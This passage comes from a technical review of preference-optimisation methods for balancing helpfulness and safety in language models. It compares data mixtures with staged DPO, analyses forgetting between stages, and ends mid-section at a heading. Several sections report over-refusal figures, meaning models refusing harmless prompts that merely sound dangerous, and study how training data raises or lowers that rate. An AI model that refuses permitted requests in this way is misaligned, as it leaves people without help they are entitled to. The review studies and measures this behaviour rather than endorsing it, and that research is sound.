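Adding safety data to the mixture appears to have made the DPO model less safe. Part of that drop may have other causes, because another team trained the helpfulness-only model, Zephyr-7b-beta. Comparing DPO with IPO is more informative because both used the same pooled pairs. IPO produced harmless responses more than twice as often. If changing the loss fixes most of the problem, the even split can't be the only cause.

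Corrado and colleagues also sampled equally from UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, and their model scored 99.93% on ToxiGen. The two teams used different safety tests and trained different parts of the model, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they do show how little can be predicted about a model from the ratio alone.

BFPO replaces the choice between two labels with a single target for each pair. Let $m$ be the reward margin of the more helpful response over the less helpful one. Let $s_h$ and $s_u$ equal 1 if the more helpful and less helpful response, respectively, is safe, and 0 if not. With β for the setting that Zhang and colleagues call τ, the loss is

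$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BFPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{m-g}{\beta}\right)^2\right], \qquad g = \tfrac{3}{2}s_h - \tfrac{1}{2}s_u - \alpha$$

They set α to 0.5, which gives four possible targets:

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.0 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1.0 |

Helpfulness therefore raises a response's ranking only if the response is safe. When both responses are unsafe, BFPO ranks the less helpful one higher, on the grounds that detailed harmful instructions are worse than vague ones. The squared loss also penalises margins above the target, so it stops increasing a pair's margin once the target is reached.

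BFPO also draws the same number of pairs from each dataset in every batch. With α set to 0, removing this rule lowered the share of harmless responses from 92.9% to 88.8% and raised helpfulness from 12.8% to 15.6%. Both datasets had 30,000 pairs, so random batches would have kept the same even split on average. The change must come from variation between batches or from chance.

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler rule for data with a helpfulness ranking and a safety label on each response. If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is. If only the less helpful response is safe, it becomes the preferred one. If both are unsafe, SafeDPO drops the pair. Training then uses the ordinary DPO loss, with an optional extra term that requires a larger margin when a safe response is paired with an unsafe one. In the ideal case, the trained model never gives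 an unsafe response.

Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO on about 27,000 training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. They report much better safety with competitive helpfulness. SafeDPO avoids having to choose a ratio between two sets of labels, but only when the same responses have both kinds of label. It would not work on HH-RLHF without further annotation.

### Filtering out conflicting pairs

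Another option is to keep only the pairs on which the objectives agree. This removes the contradiction but can also remove most of the data. When *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) tested this on image generators trained on preference pairs, filtering out conflicts discarded 82% of the training data. The filtered model did worse than one trained with the paper's own method, which keeps the conflicting pairs and conditions the model on the separate criteria.

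The same experiments confirm that conflicts harm ordinary DPO, whose performance was 11.5% lower when it was trained only on conflicting pairs than when it was trained on randomly sampled ones. Filtering out conflicting pairs can therefore help, even if it is a poor use of the data. These results are for images, and the harm for text depends on how often the labels conflict.

Filtering can also remove the examples that would teach a model what to avoid. Kim and colleagues included a baseline that drops every pair whose preferred response is unsafe. This stops the data from rewarding unsafe responses, but it also discards the pairs in which the less helpful response was the safe one. SafeDPO instead uses those pairs to train the model directly against the unsafe response. Kim and colleagues conclude from the comparison that filtering alone is not enough.

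### Ratio sweeps from 2026

Several 2026 studies varied the composition of safety data, but they used SFT rather than DPO. The two methods behaved so differently in the Cohere study that these results are at best a rough guide to DPO.

The largest sweep of mixing ratios is in the Arabic study by Zbib and colleagues, who mixed refusals of harmful prompts with helpful answers to harmless ones. In four models, cutting refusals from 30% of the data to 5% lowered over-refusal by 10 to 13 percentage points, while refusals of harmful prompts fell by only 2 to 4 points. In the fifth model, Fanar, going from 25% to 5% lowered over-refusal by 6 points but lowered refusals of harmful prompts by 9.

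Zbib and colleagues warn that these sweeps do not estimate the causal effects of the ratio or identify settings that would transfer to other models. They tested six mixtures on one model, five on another and three on each of the rest, and did not fully equalise the amount of training. The length of training could matter as much as the ratio. In one run at 30% refusals, over-refusal in the model ALLaM fell from 39.9% at checkpoint 50 to 19.5% at checkpoint 200, a larger change than across its whole ratio sweep.

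They also applied DPO after SFT, using one fixed mixture of 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful pairs. In one version, the harmless pairs ranked a helpful answer above a refusal, which should directly discourage over-refusal. Over-refusal fell from 18.6% to 13.7% in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, but training on the same pairs in the same ratio raised it from 22.0% to 31.3% in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

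Menezes and colleagues ran a more controlled sweep on their Portuguese model. They kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples fixed and varied general data from 10% to 60% of the total. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% with 10% general data to 5.9% with 50%, then rose to 11.8% with 60%. The test had only 34 prompts, so the final rise is two extra refusals. Adding general data also increased the total from about 2,000 examples to 4,500, so the models with a higher share trained for longer. The sweep supports including a good deal of general data, but not the recommended optimum of 40%.

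Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, avoided this problem by keeping every training set at 2,400 examples. One set contained only safety data. Another contained only harmless prompts that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers to counter over-refusal. The third mixed the two types equally.

| Training set | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal |
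| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Over-refusal only | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

The even mixture did much better on both measures than the average of the other two. Half the safety data produced nearly all of the safety gain, which suggests that developers can often cut the share of safety data considerably before safety suffers. Three ratios are too few to locate the best one.

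The choice of examples can matter more than their share of the mix. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on seven ordinary tasks and added 1% safety data to protect its existing safety training. Attacks succeeded 59.2% of the time on average when the safety examples were chosen at random, but 13.7% when they were chosen because the model's own responses to them showed the weakest signs of refusal. DPO does something similar automatically by giving extra weight to wrongly ranked pairs, though only to pairs already in the data.

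### Choosing a ratio in practice

Corrado and colleagues say developers usually choose the mixture by rules of thumb or by training many models on different mixtures. They cite the teams behind Llama 3 and Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, as examples. Testing every combination soon requires a lot of compute as the number of datasets grows.

AutoMixAlign adjusts the ratio of datasets during training. It first trains a specialist model on each dataset and records the specialist's loss on every pair. It then trains one general model on all the datasets and tracks how far its loss on each dataset exceeds the specialist's. Datasets with a larger gap get more weight or more samples, and a pair stops contributing once the general model matches the specialist's loss on it. The procedure takes about twice as many training steps as one ordinary DPO run, regardless of the number of datasets.

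With the mixture of helpfulness, coding and safety data, the better of the method's two versions averaged 54.4% across five benchmarks, compared with 51.0% for sampling by dataset size and 45.0% for equal sampling. With only the helpfulness and safety data, it averaged 53.8%, barely ahead of equal sampling at 53.2%. The method seems most useful for avoiding a bad ratio and to add little when a simple sampling rule already works.

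The mixing ratio can also depend on how developers build the preference pairs, because their filters determine how many pairs of each kind remain. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese model whose developers sampled several responses to each prompt, scored them with a judge model and paired the best with the worst. Their filters were stricter for helpfulness than for safety. A helpfulness pair needed a best score above 6 out of 10 and a gap of at least 2 points, while a safety pair needed a best score above 3 and a gap of at least 1. The smaller gap also affects the strength of the signal, because it allows less clear-cut pairs into the safety data.

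The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a single DPO run on more than 100,000 pairs covering writing, instruction-following and safety, with β at 0.1. For the safety pairs, the developers compared refusals written by people with refusals the SFT model produced when given a system prompt to refuse, and chose the model's. They also found that DPO helped most on tasks, such as length limits and refusals, where it is easier to tell a good response from a bad one than to list everything a good response should contain.

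## What a later stage does to an earlier objective

Sequential DPO needs no mixing ratio, but a later stage can make the model forget an earlier objective. Bhandari and colleagues measured this forgetting on HH-RLHF, HelpSteer2, PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback. They chose two objectives from each dataset and trained on them in both orders, for a total of eight two-stage runs.

### Eight two-stage runs

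All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained a LoRA adapter with β set to 0.3. Each stage made one pass through at most 9,000 pairs. After each stage, Bhandari and colleagues tested the model on held-out pairs for both objectives. The reference model changed between stages during training, but in these tests it was always the original model.

They report the mean reward margin and a "relative preference accuracy", which is the share of pairs with a positive reward margin. The original model scores 50% because all its margins are zero and ties count as half. The accuracy measures change from the original model, so a pair that the trained model ranks correctly still counts as a failure if the original favoured the chosen response more strongly.

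In the table, each arrow runs from the end of stage 1 to the end of stage 2.

| Dataset | Stage 1 objective | Stage 2 objective | Margin, stage 1 objective | Accuracy, stage 1 objective | Accuracy, stage 2 objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 0.93 → 0.71 | 67.0% → 61.4% | 38.1% → 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.73 → 0.23 | 66.1% → 55.4% | 41.1% → 59.7% |
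| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 4.05 → 3.78 | 86.1% → 80.1% | 51.2% → 59.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 0.93 → 0.72 | 66.0% → 57.0% | 45.3% → 83.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 14.07 → 16.93 | 95.6% → 95.9% | 51.4% → 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.62 → 1.23 | 67.3% → 57.4% | 73.5% → 95.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | Honesty | 8.20 → 15.11 | 85.1% → 87.8% | 84.3% → 86.0% |
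| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction-following | 5.33 → 13.11 | 82.4% → 84.1% | 85.8% → 87.9% |

Forgetting is clearest on HH-RLHF. The helpfulness margin fell by 68.8% after harmlessness training, and the harmlessness margin fell by 23.6% after helpfulness training. Dividing a margin by β and exponentiating gives the factor by which the chosen response has become more likely, relative to the rejected one, since the original model. On a typical helpfulness pair, this factor was about 11 after helpfulness training and about 2 after subsequent harmlessness training. Accuracy stayed above 50% on both objectives, so the model kept part of what it had learned.

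On HelpSteer2, the verbosity margin fell by 6.7% and the coherence margin by 22.2%, but the absolute drop was larger for verbosity (0.27 compared with 0.21). The verbosity margin was much larger after stage 1, probably because a model can easily learn to favour longer responses. The percentage drop therefore depends partly on the size of the starting margin.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness accuracy barely changed when helpfulness training came second, but helpfulness accuracy dropped by almost 10 points when harmlessness training came second. On UltraFeedback, the second stage did not harm the earlier objective in either order. Training on instruction-following alone had already raised honesty accuracy to 84.3%, so the preferred responses are evidently much the same under both sets of labels.

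### Forgetting as a side effect of the second dataset

The eight runs allow a further check, which Bhandari and colleagues did not report. They trained in both orders, so every dataset also served as stage 1 in some run. Stage 1 therefore measures how training on a dataset affects the other objective in a model that had never trained on that objective in these experiments. If forgetting is just this side effect, it should be about as large in stage 2 as in stage 1. The table gives the change in mean reward margin in both cases.

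| Training data | Objective measured | Change from the original model | Change in stage 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness | Harmlessness | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| HH-RLHF harmlessness | Helpfulness | −0.51 | −0.50 |
| HelpSteer2 coherence | Verbosity | −0.36 | −0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 verbosity | Coherence | −0.01 | −0.21 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness | Harmlessness | +1.32 | +2.86 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness | Helpfulness | +0.76 | +0.61 |
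| UltraFeedback honesty | Instruction-following | +6.15 | +6.92 |
| UltraFeedback instruction-following | Honesty | +7.47 | +7.78 |

The direction matches in all eight cases, and the size is close in most. The main exceptions are coherence, which lost far more in stage 2 than the first column would predict, and harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, which gained twice as much as predicted. The pattern resembles the ideal result, in which the stages' rewards add together, but here the effects also reach prompts outside the second dataset.

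Harmlessness pairs lower the helpfulness margin by about 0.5 whether or not the model has just trained on helpfulness. This suggests that most of the forgetting on HH-RLHF comes from a conflict between the two datasets rather than from earlier training being fragile, though the evidence is only eight figures from single runs. If that is right, pooling the datasets wouldn't remove the conflict, but the helpfulness pairs would counteract the harmlessness pairs throughout training.

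In PKU-SafeRLHF, the helpfulness pairs used in the second stage also taught harmlessness. Training the original model on them alone raised harmlessness accuracy from 50% to 73.5%, perhaps because the chosen responses in that split are mostly benign. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the survival of harmlessness to its strong training signal, since many pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe response. But because the second stage also taught harmlessness, the experiment doesn't show whether a strongly learned objective would survive a stage that worked against it.

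### How far the results generalise

Bhandari and colleagues used one random seed for every run, so nobody knows how much their accuracy results would vary if they repeated the training. They also tested only one model, with the same learning rate for every objective. These limitations are a bigger concern than sampling error, because the accuracy losses on HH-RLHF were 5.6 and 10.7 points, while the standard error of a difference between two accuracies is at most about two points with 1,000 test pairs.

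Using adapters may have reduced the forgetting. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning. In the paper's own experiments, which number more than 3,000, LoRA was much more sensitive to the learning rate than to other settings. Changing the learning rate in stage 2 could therefore affect both how well the model learns the new objective and how much it forgets.

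The evaluation also used no generated text, only the log-probabilities of fixed responses from the datasets. A model can change how it ranks two responses without writing anything like either of them. The Portuguese model of Menezes and colleagues, for example, learned to rank refusals highly but gave none when tested. A lower helpfulness margin might therefore accompany either a small or a large change in the answers that users see.

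Finally, there was no mixed-training baseline. The two-stage models ended up worse on both HH-RLHF objectives than models trained on either one alone, but a mixed run on the same pairs might have produced a similar compromise. Other sequential experiments had much worse results, including those of Lou and colleagues, in which plain sequential DPO collapsed, so the mild forgetting in these eight runs is not a general property of sequential DPO.

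### What averages hide

In the PKU-SafeRLHF run that trained on helpfulness first, harmlessness training lowered helpfulness accuracy from 67.3% to 57.4% but nearly doubled the mean helpfulness margin, from 0.62 to 1.23. This can happen when fewer pairs have positive margins but those margins are much larger. For example, if 67 of 100 pairs start with a margin of 1.5 and the other 33 with −1.2, the mean is 0.61. If 57 pairs then have a margin of 6 and the other 43 have −5.1, the mean rises to 1.23.

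When Bhandari and colleagues trained the original model on harmlessness alone, the mean helpfulness margin rose to 0.76 but accuracy reached only 51.4%. Harmlessness training seems to have produced large margins in both directions on the helpfulness pairs, largely regardless of which response was more helpful. Bhandari and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy as the clearer evidence of forgetting, which seems right because a few extreme pairs can dominate a mean.

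To see changes in individual pairs, they also computed a second kind of margin:

$$m_i = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. This per-token margin uses no reference model, so it measures the model's current preference instead of how far that preference has moved. It also corrects for the lower log-probabilities that long responses have because they contain more tokens.

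They then sorted the pairs by their per-token margin after stage 1 and divided them into quarters. The model favoured the chosen response least in the lowest quarter and most in the highest. In the table, a minus sign means that stage 2 lowered the margin.

| Stages | Objective measured | Mean change | Pairs that improved | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness → helpfulness | Harmlessness | −0.013 | 47.5% | −0.025 | −0.009 |
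| HH-RLHF, helpfulness → harmlessness | Helpfulness | −0.042 | 39.3% | 0.000 | −0.093 |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity → coherence | Verbosity | +0.023 | 60.9% | −0.011 | +0.083 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence → verbosity | Coherence | +0.004 | 43.1% | +0.035 | −0.019 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness → helpfulness | Harmlessness | +0.080 | 71.8% | +0.032 | +0.151 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness → harmlessness | Helpfulness | +0.024 | 51.3% | +0.017 | +0.064 |
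| UltraFeedback, instruction-following → honesty | Instruction-following | +0.314 | 80.8% | +0.106 | +0.805 |
| UltraFeedback, honesty → instruction-following | Honesty | +0.332 | 78.3% | +0.019 | +1.027 |

Even where forgetting was worst, 39% of the helpfulness pairs improved. Most of the decline was in pairs the model had been surest about. On UltraFeedback, however, such pairs gained the most. Both objectives improved on average there, but about a fifth of all pairs got worse.

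Sorting the pairs this way introduces a bias. Some pairs reach the highest quarter partly by chance in one training run, and their margins would tend to fall after any further training. This regression to the mean may explain part of the helpfulness result on HH-RLHF. It can't explain the results on UltraFeedback or PKU-SafeRLHF, where the highest quarter's lead over the others grew.

Whether forgetting appears can depend on which margin is used. After coherence training, the reward margin and accuracy for verbosity both fell, but the per-token margin rose on most pairs. Length may be the reason, since the chosen response in a verbosity pair is usually the longer one. If stage 2 lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a chosen response of 300 tokens loses 3 and a rejected response of 100 tokens loses 1. The total log-probability gap falls by 2, but the per-token margin doesn't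 change. A general shift in the model's writing can therefore look like a loss of its preference for detail.

### Do the objectives' gradients oppose each other?

A common explanation for forgetting is that the two objectives pull the weights in opposite directions. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the losses for the earlier and later objectives. A small training step on the later objective, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the loss on the earlier one by approximately

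$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_1 \approx -\eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2 = -\eta\, \|g_1\|\,\|g_2\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. If the cosine is negative, the step makes the model worse on the earlier objective. If it is zero, the step has no effect to a first approximation.

In some preference data, conflict between objectives is unavoidable. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on 92,858 pairs of summaries labeled for both quality and conciseness. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was the longer one, so the two labels disagreed. Reversing a label only changes the sign of the margin, so the two DPO gradients for such a pair point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. When Chen and colleagues weighted the objectives unequally in a single run, ordinary weighted DPO generally improved the favoured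 one at the other's expense. Their own method, which adjusts each step to help the objective that would otherwise gain least, improved both.

The HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF data used by Bhandari and colleagues contain no reversed pairs, so any opposition between the earlier and later objectives has to come from the way different pairs affect shared weights. To test for this, they compared the current gradient with the gradient of the earlier objective on a fixed batch of pairs, at five to eight points during each stage 2 run. In all eight runs, the average cosine similarity was between −0.007 and +0.028. On HH-RLHF, where forgetting was clearest, it was −0.004 in one training order and −0.007 in the other.

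These values are small compared with those in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), which measured the cosine between the gradients of a user's fine-tuning task and a safety objective. That cosine was 0.02 when the user's data contained no harmful examples and fell to −0.16 at the highest share of harmful examples. The HH-RLHF values are more than twenty times smaller in magnitude than −0.16, which counts against strong, direct opposition as the cause of forgetting. Bhandari and colleagues instead suggest drift, unequal signal strength or the absence of the earlier data. They call their evidence suggestive because they measured gradients only for the adapter weights and used a single fixed batch for the earlier objective.

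UltraFeedback gives another reason to be cautious about the gradient cosine. Training on either of its objectives greatly raised the margin of the other, so the gradients should have been aligned for much of the training, but the measured cosines were only +0.004 and −0.001. The cosine could also be close to zero when two objectives harm each other.

Noise is a likely reason that the cosine is close to zero. Chen and colleagues note that gradient directions are particularly noisy in models with so many parameters, and noise in either gradient pulls the cosine towards zero. Comparing two batches from the same dataset would show how high the cosine can get in this setup, but Bhandari and colleagues report no such baseline. Even a slightly negative cosine can substantially harm the earlier objective if it persists for hundreds of steps.

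A single cosine for the whole adapter could also hide opposition in a small part of the model. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) scored individual attention heads, the parallel units a transformer uses to relate words to each other. A head scored highly if its safety and general-ability gradients opposed each other and disabling it harmed general ability more than safety. They then applied safety training to only a quarter of the heads at a time.

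| Heads trained | General ability, Llama | Safety, Llama | General ability, Qwen | Safety, Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 66.1% | 67.2% | 76.9% | 57.3% |
| Highest conflict scores | 56.0% | 91.8% | 54.8% | 77.3% |
| Lowest conflict scores | 61.3% | 92.6% | 73.3% | 81.5% |
| Random | 57.8% | 94.4% | 70.5% | 78.6% |

In the Llama model, which Bhandari and colleagues also used, training the high-conflict heads reduced general ability about twice as much as training the low-conflict ones, while safety was nearly the same. The difference was far larger in Qwen. The results suggest that interference can be concentrated in a few places, but they don't isolate the role of gradients, because the score also includes the effect of disabling each head. Cai and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so the same heads might not matter under DPO.

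### What the adapter's movement reveals

Bhandari and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence that later stages do not directly oppose earlier ones. They combined all the adapter's weights into one vector and compared this vector after each stage. Stage 2 moved it by only 4.5% to 16.1% of its stage 1 length, always nearly at right angles to its stage 1 direction, with cosines between −0.007 and +0.004. They concluded that later training moves the adapter sideways rather than reversing the earlier stage.

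This evidence is much weaker than it looks, because the stage 1 vector consists almost entirely of random starting values. Bhandari and colleagues used Hugging Face's PEFT library. According to its documentation, LoRA's matrix $B$ starts at zero by default, and its other matrix, $A$, starts with random numbers. If $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, the default draws each number uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$. The average square of such a number is $1/(3n)$, so the expected squared length of $A$, which contains $rn$ numbers, is $r/3$.

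Bhandari and colleagues adapted seven matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, or 224 in total, at rank 32. The expected length of the whole adapter before any training is therefore

$$\sqrt{224 \times \tfrac{32}{3}} \approx 48.9$$

The reported lengths after stage 1 are 48.8 to 48.9 for three of the datasets and 49.4 for UltraFeedback. Stage 1 training hardly changed the length. This calculation is new to this report and assumes that Bhandari and colleagues kept the default initialisation. They do not specify this, but the close match makes it very likely.

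Almost any movement will be nearly at right angles to a random vector with 84 million numbers, so the reported angles are what chance would produce. Even a complete reversal of stage 1 would have been hard to spot. On HH-RLHF, stage 2 moved the adapter by about 9% of its length. If stage 1 had moved it equally far, at right angles to the starting values, undoing that movement exactly would give a cosine of about −0.09, or an angle of 95°, which many readers would also call nearly orthogonal.

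An earlier study of adapters is consistent with this. In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa, a smaller language model, on different tasks from identical starting values. The $A$ matrices came out similar across tasks, while the $B$ matrices reflected the task. In the comparison by Bhandari and colleagues, the random part of $A$ obscures what $B$ has learned.

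Bhandari and colleagues treat the adapter analysis only as supporting evidence. They point out that doubling $A$ and halving $B$ would change the vector without changing the model. Comparing the products $BA$ after each stage would be a better test, but they describe it as memory-intensive for a model of this size. Subtracting the starting values before measuring the angle would take less memory and remove the main problem.

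### Forgetting across whole training pipelines

Researchers have studied catastrophic forgetting in small neural networks since the 1980s. A standard measure is backward transfer, the effect of learning a new task on performance on earlier ones. Averages can hide forgetting, because a model that forgets one fact and learns another shows no net change. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore compared answers question by question in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They counted a question as forgotten if a model answered it correctly before a training stage but incorrectly afterwards, and as gained if the reverse happened.

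They tested almost 30 combinations of models and training methods on 12 benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. The table shows some of their results, as percentages of all questions.

| Training | Model | Forgotten | Gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
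| Reasoning training, small dataset | s1.1 32B | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| Reasoning training, large dataset | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8% | 4.2% |

The first row covers the training Meta used to turn its base model into the one that Bhandari and colleagues started from. The net gain was under one percentage point, but more than a fifth of the answers changed. On questions about sports and films, which Harmon and colleagues group as "culture", forgetting was 25.3% and the gain was 3.9%. In maths, forgetting was 7.3% and the gain was 19.3%.

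These figures already include a correction for lucky guesses, since a model that guesses on a multiple-choice question may be right once and wrong the next time. For questions with $k$ options and accuracies $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$, Harmon and colleagues subtract

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

from the share of forgotten questions. The first factor estimates how many questions the model got right by luck, and the second is the chance of getting a question wrong afterwards.

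The correction for guessing may be too small. It treats questions the model guessed on before as no more likely than others to be answered wrongly afterwards. With four options and 60% accuracy both times, it subtracts 5.3 points. If the model instead guesses afresh on the same questions both times, luck alone would produce 10 points of apparent forgetting. Some of the near-equal losses and gains for Llama could therefore be noise, but noise can't explain the lopsided results for culture and maths.

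Some of the apparent forgetting was also a change in format. Models trained on code sometimes put their answers inside a program, where the scoring software could not easily find them. Harmon and colleagues therefore warn that a model may still have the underlying knowledge when its answer is newly wrong.

Overall, they found less forgetting in widely used training pipelines than earlier research had suggested, with large differences between subjects and methods. That fits the uneven results of Bhandari and colleagues, but it is weak evidence about sequential DPO, because most of the tests concerned knowledge and the pipelines combined several training methods. Counting individual changes would be useful for preferences as well. Bhandari and colleagues report how many pairs had a lower margin after stage 2, but not how many went from a correct ranking to an incorrect one, which would be a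 better sign that a preference was lost.

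## Direct comparisons of stages and mixtures

Four studies from 2024 to 2026 trained models both in stages and on a mixture. Neither procedure consistently performed better. In three of the studies, the two procedures also used different data or labels. The fourth used the same pairs for both and found only small differences, but it tested a very small model on datasets that didn't conflict.

### What has to be equal

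A comparison isolates the effect of training in stages only if both procedures use the same pairs with the same labels, the same number of training steps, and comparable values of β. Researchers also have to report which reference model each stage used, because that choice can matter more than the choice between stages and a mixture.

Equal settings are still not enough, because stages with a moving reference let the model drift further from the original. In the comply-or-refuse example, this looser constraint accounted for most of the gap between the staged and mixed models. A fair test therefore also has to match the total movement from the original model $\pi_0$, which researchers can measure as

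$$D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Researchers can estimate how far training has moved a model $\pi$ by sampling responses from it and averaging how much more likely each response has become. They can then adjust β or the stopping point until sequential and mixed training have moved their models equally far. None of the four studies did this.

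### Ten datasets on Llama 3 and Mistral

The comparison with the widest range of data comes from *Mix Data or Merge Models? Balancing the Helpfulness, Honesty, and Harmlessness* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which is mainly about model merging and is separate from the Cohere study with a similar title. Yang, Jin and colleagues used DPO to train all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on ten preference datasets. Four of these reward helpfulness, two reward honesty and one rewards harmlessness. UltraFeedback covers both helpfulness and honesty, while PKU-SafeRLHF and Nectar cover helpfulness and harmlessness.

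They built three kinds of mixture from the ten datasets:

- The heuristic mixture set the ratio of honesty and harmlessness data to helpfulness data at 1/5, 1/10 or 1/20. Yang and colleagues reported whichever ratio had the best average score, usually 1/10.
- The ArmoRM mixture selected data using a reward model of that name, which scores responses on several qualities.
- The Hummer mixture used feedback from GPT-4 to measure conflict between the datasets and kept it below 20%.

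The sequence had three stages. Stage 1 used the helpfulness-and-honesty data, stage 2 the helpfulness-and-harmlessness data and stage 3 the helpfulness data.

Helpfulness is the average of eight benchmarks, mostly of maths, coding and knowledge. Honesty is the share of 500 answers without hallucinations. Harmlessness averages two scores: the share of safe responses on SaladBench, and the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model answers on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. The normalised gain is the average relative improvement across the three objectives. The results for Llama were:

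| Training | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safe responses | Harmless prompts answered | Normalised gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before DPO) | 58.8 | 53.5% | 91.2% | 27.0% | – |
| Heuristic mixture | 59.7 | 54.7% | 92.1% | 35.4% | +3.9% |
| ArmoRM mixture | 60.2 | 55.5% | 92.1% | 42.1% | +7.7% |
| Hummer mixture | 60.4 | 55.6% | 92.1% | 50.1% | +10.2% |
| After stage 1 | 59.9 | 56.0% | 90.9% | 39.8% | +5.7% |
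| After stage 2 | 58.1 | 52.2% | 90.6% | 78.0% | +13.0% |
| After stage 3 | 58.7 | 53.2% | 90.6% | 71.6% | +12.2% |

The sequence beats every mixture on normalised gain, but only because it reduces over-refusal. The final model is worse than the Hummer mixture on helpfulness, honesty and safe responses, and slightly worse than the untrained model on all three. Llama originally answered only 27% of the harmless prompts, and relative gain magnifies improvement from such a low start.

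Leaving OR-Bench out reverses the ranking. Recalculated from the individual benchmark scores, the sequence then has a gain of −0.6%, and the three mixtures have gains of 1.6% to 2.4%. (Some of the published averages don't match the individual scores. With OR-Bench included, correcting them lowers the Hummer mixture's gain to 8.8% and leaves the sequence at 12.1%, so the errors don't explain the sequence's lead.)

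The other gaps are less certain than the one on over-refusal. The difference in honesty between the sequence and the Hummer mixture is 12 answers out of 500, which could easily be chance. The helpfulness average is also a poor measure of ordinary conversation. Its only chat benchmark, MT-Bench, has a ten-point scale, so it barely affects an average with seven percentages. On MT-Bench, the model scored 8.25 before training, 8.03 after the sequence and 8.58 after the Hummer mixture.

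On Mistral, the sequence gained 0.35% and the mixtures gained 0.2% to 1.5%. The underlying pattern was much the same as on Llama. The sequence raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 74.7% to 83.2%, while the mixtures left it at 73.0% to 75.6%. Honesty fell from 62.2% to 57.4% in the sequence but stayed at about 62% in the mixtures. Mistral already answered most harmless prompts, so the sequence's improvement in over-refusal only slightly outweighed its loss of honesty.

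The difference in data is a simpler explanation for these results than the idea that stages themselves reduce over-refusal and mixtures themselves preserve honesty. The mixtures could draw on the two honesty datasets and the harmlessness dataset, which the sequence never used. Yang and colleagues also trained a separate model on each group of datasets, and those models show the effect of the missing data.

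| Training data | In the sequence? | Harmless prompts answered, Llama | Honesty, Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before DPO) | – | 27.0% | 62.2% |
| Helpfulness and honesty | Yes | 39.8% | 61.3% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Yes | 58.9% | 50.6% |
| Helpfulness | Yes | 42.1% | 60.6% |
| Honesty | No | 22.0% | 65.2% |
| Harmlessness | No | 27.9% | 59.0% |

Each of the three groups in the sequence reduced Llama's over-refusal when used alone. The omitted honesty data made over-refusal worse, and the omitted harmlessness data hardly changed it. On Mistral, the honesty data was the only group that improved honesty. Leaving out the honesty data would therefore tend to reduce over-refusal and harm honesty even if training in stages had no effect.

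Tuning was also unequal, because the heuristic mixture was tried at three ratios and the sequence in only one order. Yang and colleagues searched four values of β and two learning rates when training the separate models, but their list of training settings omits the reference model for stages 2 and 3. The total distance the model moved from its starting point could therefore differ considerably between the sequence and the mixtures.

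### Conflicting labels on Llama 2

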